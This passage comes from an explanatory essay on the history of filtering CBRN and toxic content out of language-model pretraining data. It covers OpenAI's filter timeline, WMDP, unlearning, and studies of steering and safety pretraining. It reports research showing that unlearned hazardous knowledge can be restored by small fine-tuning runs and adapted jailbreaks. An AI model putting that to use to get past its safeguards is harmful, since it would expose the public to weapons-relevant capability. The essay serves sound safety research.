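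*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports similar damage to models' handling of African-American English from methods applied after pretraining, and also attributes it to biased labels. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on data filtered for toxicity generated less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity.

Welbl and colleagues also tested a much simpler safeguard. They had the unfiltered model write up to four continuations and used a second classifier to pick an acceptable one. This cut the share of toxic prompts that led to toxic text to 31 percent, lower than the strictest data filter did, without training a new model. Combining the two worked best, cutting the share to 8 percent. A developer reading this in 2022 could reasonably have decided to check outputs first and filter data only as an extra precaution.

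These results are weak evidence about CBRN filtering, because the strictest toxicity filter removed about nine times as large a share of documents as the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*, and rudeness is much harder to define than a laboratory method. But they were the main published evidence on how filtering for safety affects a model, and much of it was discouraging.

### When OpenAI started filtering CBRN data

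Checking explanations for the slow spread against the timeline requires knowing when developers started filtering, which may be well before they said so. The best-documented case is OpenAI's filter for GPT-4o, which OpenAI disclosed in August 2024, a year before it released gpt-oss.

The filter must be older than that. GPT-4o's pretraining data ran to October 2023, and outside testers started working with early versions of the model in early March 2024, so OpenAI probably filtered at least most of the data between those dates. This is an inference, because OpenAI doesn't give a date and could have continued pretraining after the first tests.

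OpenAI's later documents conflict on when it began filtering CBRN content. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, lists the removal of sensitive CBRN content among the safeguards "introduced in o-series", the family of reasoning models that followed GPT-4o. OpenAI may have expanded an existing filter for these models, since its system card for o1 (OpenAI, 2024) refers to "broader pre-training mitigations". The o3-mini list could also be carelessly worded. The gpt-oss model card supports the earlier date, since it attributes the CBRN filters to GPT-4o.

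The o1 card also shows how easily readers can miss a filter. Its training-data section gives only sexual material as an example of what OpenAI removed, and the CBRN filter appears 13 pages later, in a list of safeguards. The training-data section also contains the general phrase about "rigorous filtering" that OpenAI later used for GPT-5. Since OpenAI did filter CBRN data for o1, the phrase doesn't indicate that it had stopped doing so for GPT-5.

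The 2024 disclosure seems to have attracted little attention. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an outside analysis of o1-preview's tests, gives removing CBRN-related training data as an example of an extra safeguard OpenAI would have needed if it had rated the model high risk. The analysis doesn't mention that OpenAI had already reported removing some, though the author may have meant removing more.

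The table gives the main dates against which to check the explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI reports filtering erotic text for GPT-4 |
| October 2023 to early 2024 | OpenAI probably applies a CBRN filter to GPT-4o's data |
| March 2024 | Researchers release WMDP and a method for unlearning hazardous knowledge |
| August 2024 | OpenAI discloses the GPT-4o filter |
| September 2024 | OpenAI rates o1-preview a medium CBRN risk; researchers show that unlearned knowledge is easy to recover |
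| May 2025 | Anthropic can't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needs its stronger CBRN safeguards |
| June 2025 | OpenAI predicts that its coming models will reach its High threshold in biology |
| August 2025 | *Deep Ignorance*, Anthropic's filtering experiment and gpt-oss appear |

### Were the models dangerous enough?

A company has little reason to remove weapons knowledge from a model that is too weak to use it. OpenAI's o1 system card gives this explanation some support. In it, OpenAI writes that it strengthened its safeguards "in response to increasing capabilities", focusing on CBRN and political persuasion because both risks had recently risen to medium. Data filtering is the first safeguard listed.

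OpenAI's tests of o1 had given it reason for concern. Biologists compared answers from a version without safeguards with human experts' answers, and judged the model's more accurate 75 percent of the time. On questions about why virology experiments had failed, o1 scored 59 percent, 18 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but could not enable novices to make one.

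However, OpenAI had apparently filtered GPT-4o's data before any of its models reached the medium level. It may have been preparing for more capable models, or found it easy to add CBRN to a filter that already covered abuse and violence.

Other developers' warnings mostly date from 2025. Google wrote in its model card for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, that revisions over the next few months could reach its critical level for helping novices. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't need the stronger ASL-3 safeguards but saw a real possibility that its next models would. In June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its coming models to reach the High threshold.

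These dates fit the rise in interest well, but they don't explain which safeguards developers chose. OpenAI's June 2025 post describes refusal training, constant monitoring, account suspensions, adversarial testing and security for model weights. It doesn't mention data filtering, although OpenAI had been filtering for more than a year. OpenAI did say it was withholding some sensitive details. Anthropic's announcement for Claude Opus 4 also focuses on classifiers and security.

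Timing may be part of the reason filtering spread slowly. A developer that sees a warning in its test results can add a classifier before release, but it can't filter the data until it next pretrains a model, so a filtered model would take months to appear.

### Measuring hazardous knowledge

Before March 2024, researchers had no public test of whether a CBRN filter worked. The WMDP team wrote that existing tests were private and covered only a few ways of misusing a model, which made it hard for outsiders to study how to reduce the risk. So that they could publish their own test, they had at least two experts from different organisations check each question and removed sensitive and export-controlled information.

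A good explanation for the lack of outside research is that there was no test before WMDP. O'Brien's team and Chen's team both relied on WMDP, and their studies appeared 17 months after it, a plausible amount of time to build a filter, train several models and write up the results.

The lack of a public benchmark for hazardous knowledge before WMDP is a poor explanation for what companies did, because they had their own tests. OpenAI seems to have filtered GPT-4o's data before WMDP came out. If other companies didn't filter, they could still have measured its effect.

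### The promise of unlearning

The WMDP benchmark was meant to encourage unlearning rather than filtering. The WMDP paper objected that users could restore filtered knowledge by fine-tuning the model, and that most people outside the developer have no say in what goes into the pretraining data. With unlearning, the provider of a closed model could remove the knowledge just before serving it, even after a customer had fine-tuned the model.

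"The WMDP Benchmark" also introduced a method called CUT for removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model. CUT trains the model further, pushing its internal signals on hazardous text in a direction that disrupts its use of the knowledge, while keeping its signals on harmless text close to what they were before. The method lowered WMDP scores substantially and mostly preserved general ability, and the team couldn't recover the knowledge with adversarial prompts or by reading the model's internal signals. A developer that believed these results could expect to fix a finished model for far less than the cost of pretraining another one.

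Six months later, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that this kind of protection was fragile. They recovered most of the hazardous abilities removed by RMU, a leading method, by fine-tuning the model on ten examples unrelated to the removed subject. They also adapted jailbreaks that earlier researchers had found ineffective against unlearning so that they worked. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) cited several studies with similar findings and added that methods designed to resist retraining were inefficient or unstable, or made models worse at harmless tasks.

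One objection to filtering is that users can restore the removed knowledge, but unlearned knowledge turned out to be even easier to restore. O'Brien's team compared the two methods directly in 2025, and that comparison became the main argument for filtering.

Unlearning can explain only a short part of the delay, though. According to the WMDP team, nobody had shown before 2024 that unlearning could remove the scientific knowledge that makes misuse possible. It looked like a strong alternative for about six months, and no developer has cited it as a reason not to filter. It more likely diverted researchers than companies. Research on unlearning continued despite its weaknesses. *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) uses WMDP to test a new unlearning method on a 7-billion-parameter model.

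### Whether a model has to know harm to refuse it

Another reason to keep harmful text is that a model might need to have seen harm to recognise and refuse it. Welbl and colleagues found weak evidence of this in 2021, when a toxicity detector that used the filtered model's internal signals worked slightly less well than one that used the unfiltered model's. The most direct evidence came from two academic teams in the spring of 2025.

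Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web documents from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). They trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on all of the documents and another only on those that scored 0, then gave both models refusal training. After fine-tuning both on school mathematics problems, as a customer might, they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. The model trained only on the safest documents complied 43.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for the model trained on all of them.

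Adding material about harm worked better than removing it. When Maini and colleagues rewrote moderately harmful documents as educational ones, the rate fell to 33.6 percent. Adding refusals of requests based on the worst documents lowered it to 25.1 percent, and adding lessons on why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20 percent. The team concluded that the model trained only on safe text had never learned how to respond to unsafe text.

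In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on clean web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. They then tried to make each model less toxic by steering, which shifts a model's internal signals away from toxicity as it generates text.

| Training data | Toxicity without steering | With weak steering | With strong steering |
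|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10 percent from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The scores run from 0 to 100 on one of the study's two toxicity tests. The model trained on 4chan data started out more toxic but was much easier to correct. Li and colleagues think this is because a model trained on little toxic text doesn't represent toxicity separately from other things, so steering against it also disturbs unrelated abilities. But the steered models became more toxic again when 4chan made up over 10 percent of the training data.

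Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's general language ability more than the clean model's, so the lowest score in the table exaggerates the 4chan model's advantage. The evidence on jailbreaks is even weaker, because the difference between the models could be due to chance. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 38.5 percent of 200 prompts for the 4chan model and 46 percent for the clean one.

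These results seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering worked well. O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, from precise knowledge, which a model learns from only a few documents.

The distinction fits the published results, but O'Brien and colleagues proposed it after seeing them, so it still needs a separate test, such as training models of the same size with each kind of filter and attacking them all in the same way. The two kinds of harm may also interact. If a model rarely sees text about pathogens, it may have trouble telling a dangerous question from an ordinary medical one. Rathi and Radford found this problem when they filtered whole medical documents, but not when they filtered single tokens.

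The idea that models need to know about harm doesn't explain very well why filtering was slow to spread. The strongest evidence for it appeared in 2025, just as interest in CBRN filtering was growing, and concerned toxicity rather than CBRN. Earlier studies might have made developers cautious, but Wei didn't mention this problem when he explained why Anthropic decided not to filter.

### Who could run the experiments

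Academic researchers could afford some filtering experiments. Li and colleagues trained 12 models, each in less than 12 hours on 16 H100 chips (at most 192 chip-hours). At about $1.60 per chip-hour, all 12 would have cost less than $4,000. One full run for *Deep Ignorance* took about 80 times as many chip-hours as one of Li and colleagues' runs.

Small models can produce toxic text but mostly lack weapons-relevant knowledge, so a university group could study toxicity filters years before it could study CBRN filters at a useful scale. O'Brien and colleagues note that the other open studies of filtering and safety at the time used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

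The expense of training large enough models probably delayed the public evidence more than the lack of a test did, since only a handful of outside groups could have trained them even after WMDP appeared. But expense doesn't explain why companies with far larger budgets published nothing comparable. DeepMind had the resources to train several filtered models in 2021. Any leading developer could have run a similar experiment on biology once it had a private test, and some may have done so without publishing the results.

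OpenAI's account suggests a simpler reason why companies gave filtering a low priority. In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI writes that most effective safeguards come after pretraining, because filtering data alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms", and calls filtering an additional layer of defence. This view fits the record from GPT-4 in 2023 to the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in mid-2025. It is also understandable, since later safeguards were easier to change and had to cover many harms besides weapons.

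### What changed in 2025

Several of these conditions changed within a few months in 2025. Leading developers said their models were close to dangerous levels of capability in biology or might already have reached them, and researchers had already shown that unlearning was easy to undo. In August, *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's experiment gave detailed public evidence for filtering, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

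Practice has changed less than the research. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers had mentioned filtering harmful pretraining data, but none had explained precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the results. That is still largely true of commercial language models. Since that paper, Meta has credited data filtering for some of Muse Spark's refusals and Moonshot has filtered hacking material, while Anthropic has said it decided against filtering for chemical and biological weapons.

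Some of this apparent spread may be companies describing filters they already had, as OpenAI did in 2024. Meta didn't say when it began filtering, so it could have started before or after the 2025 research.
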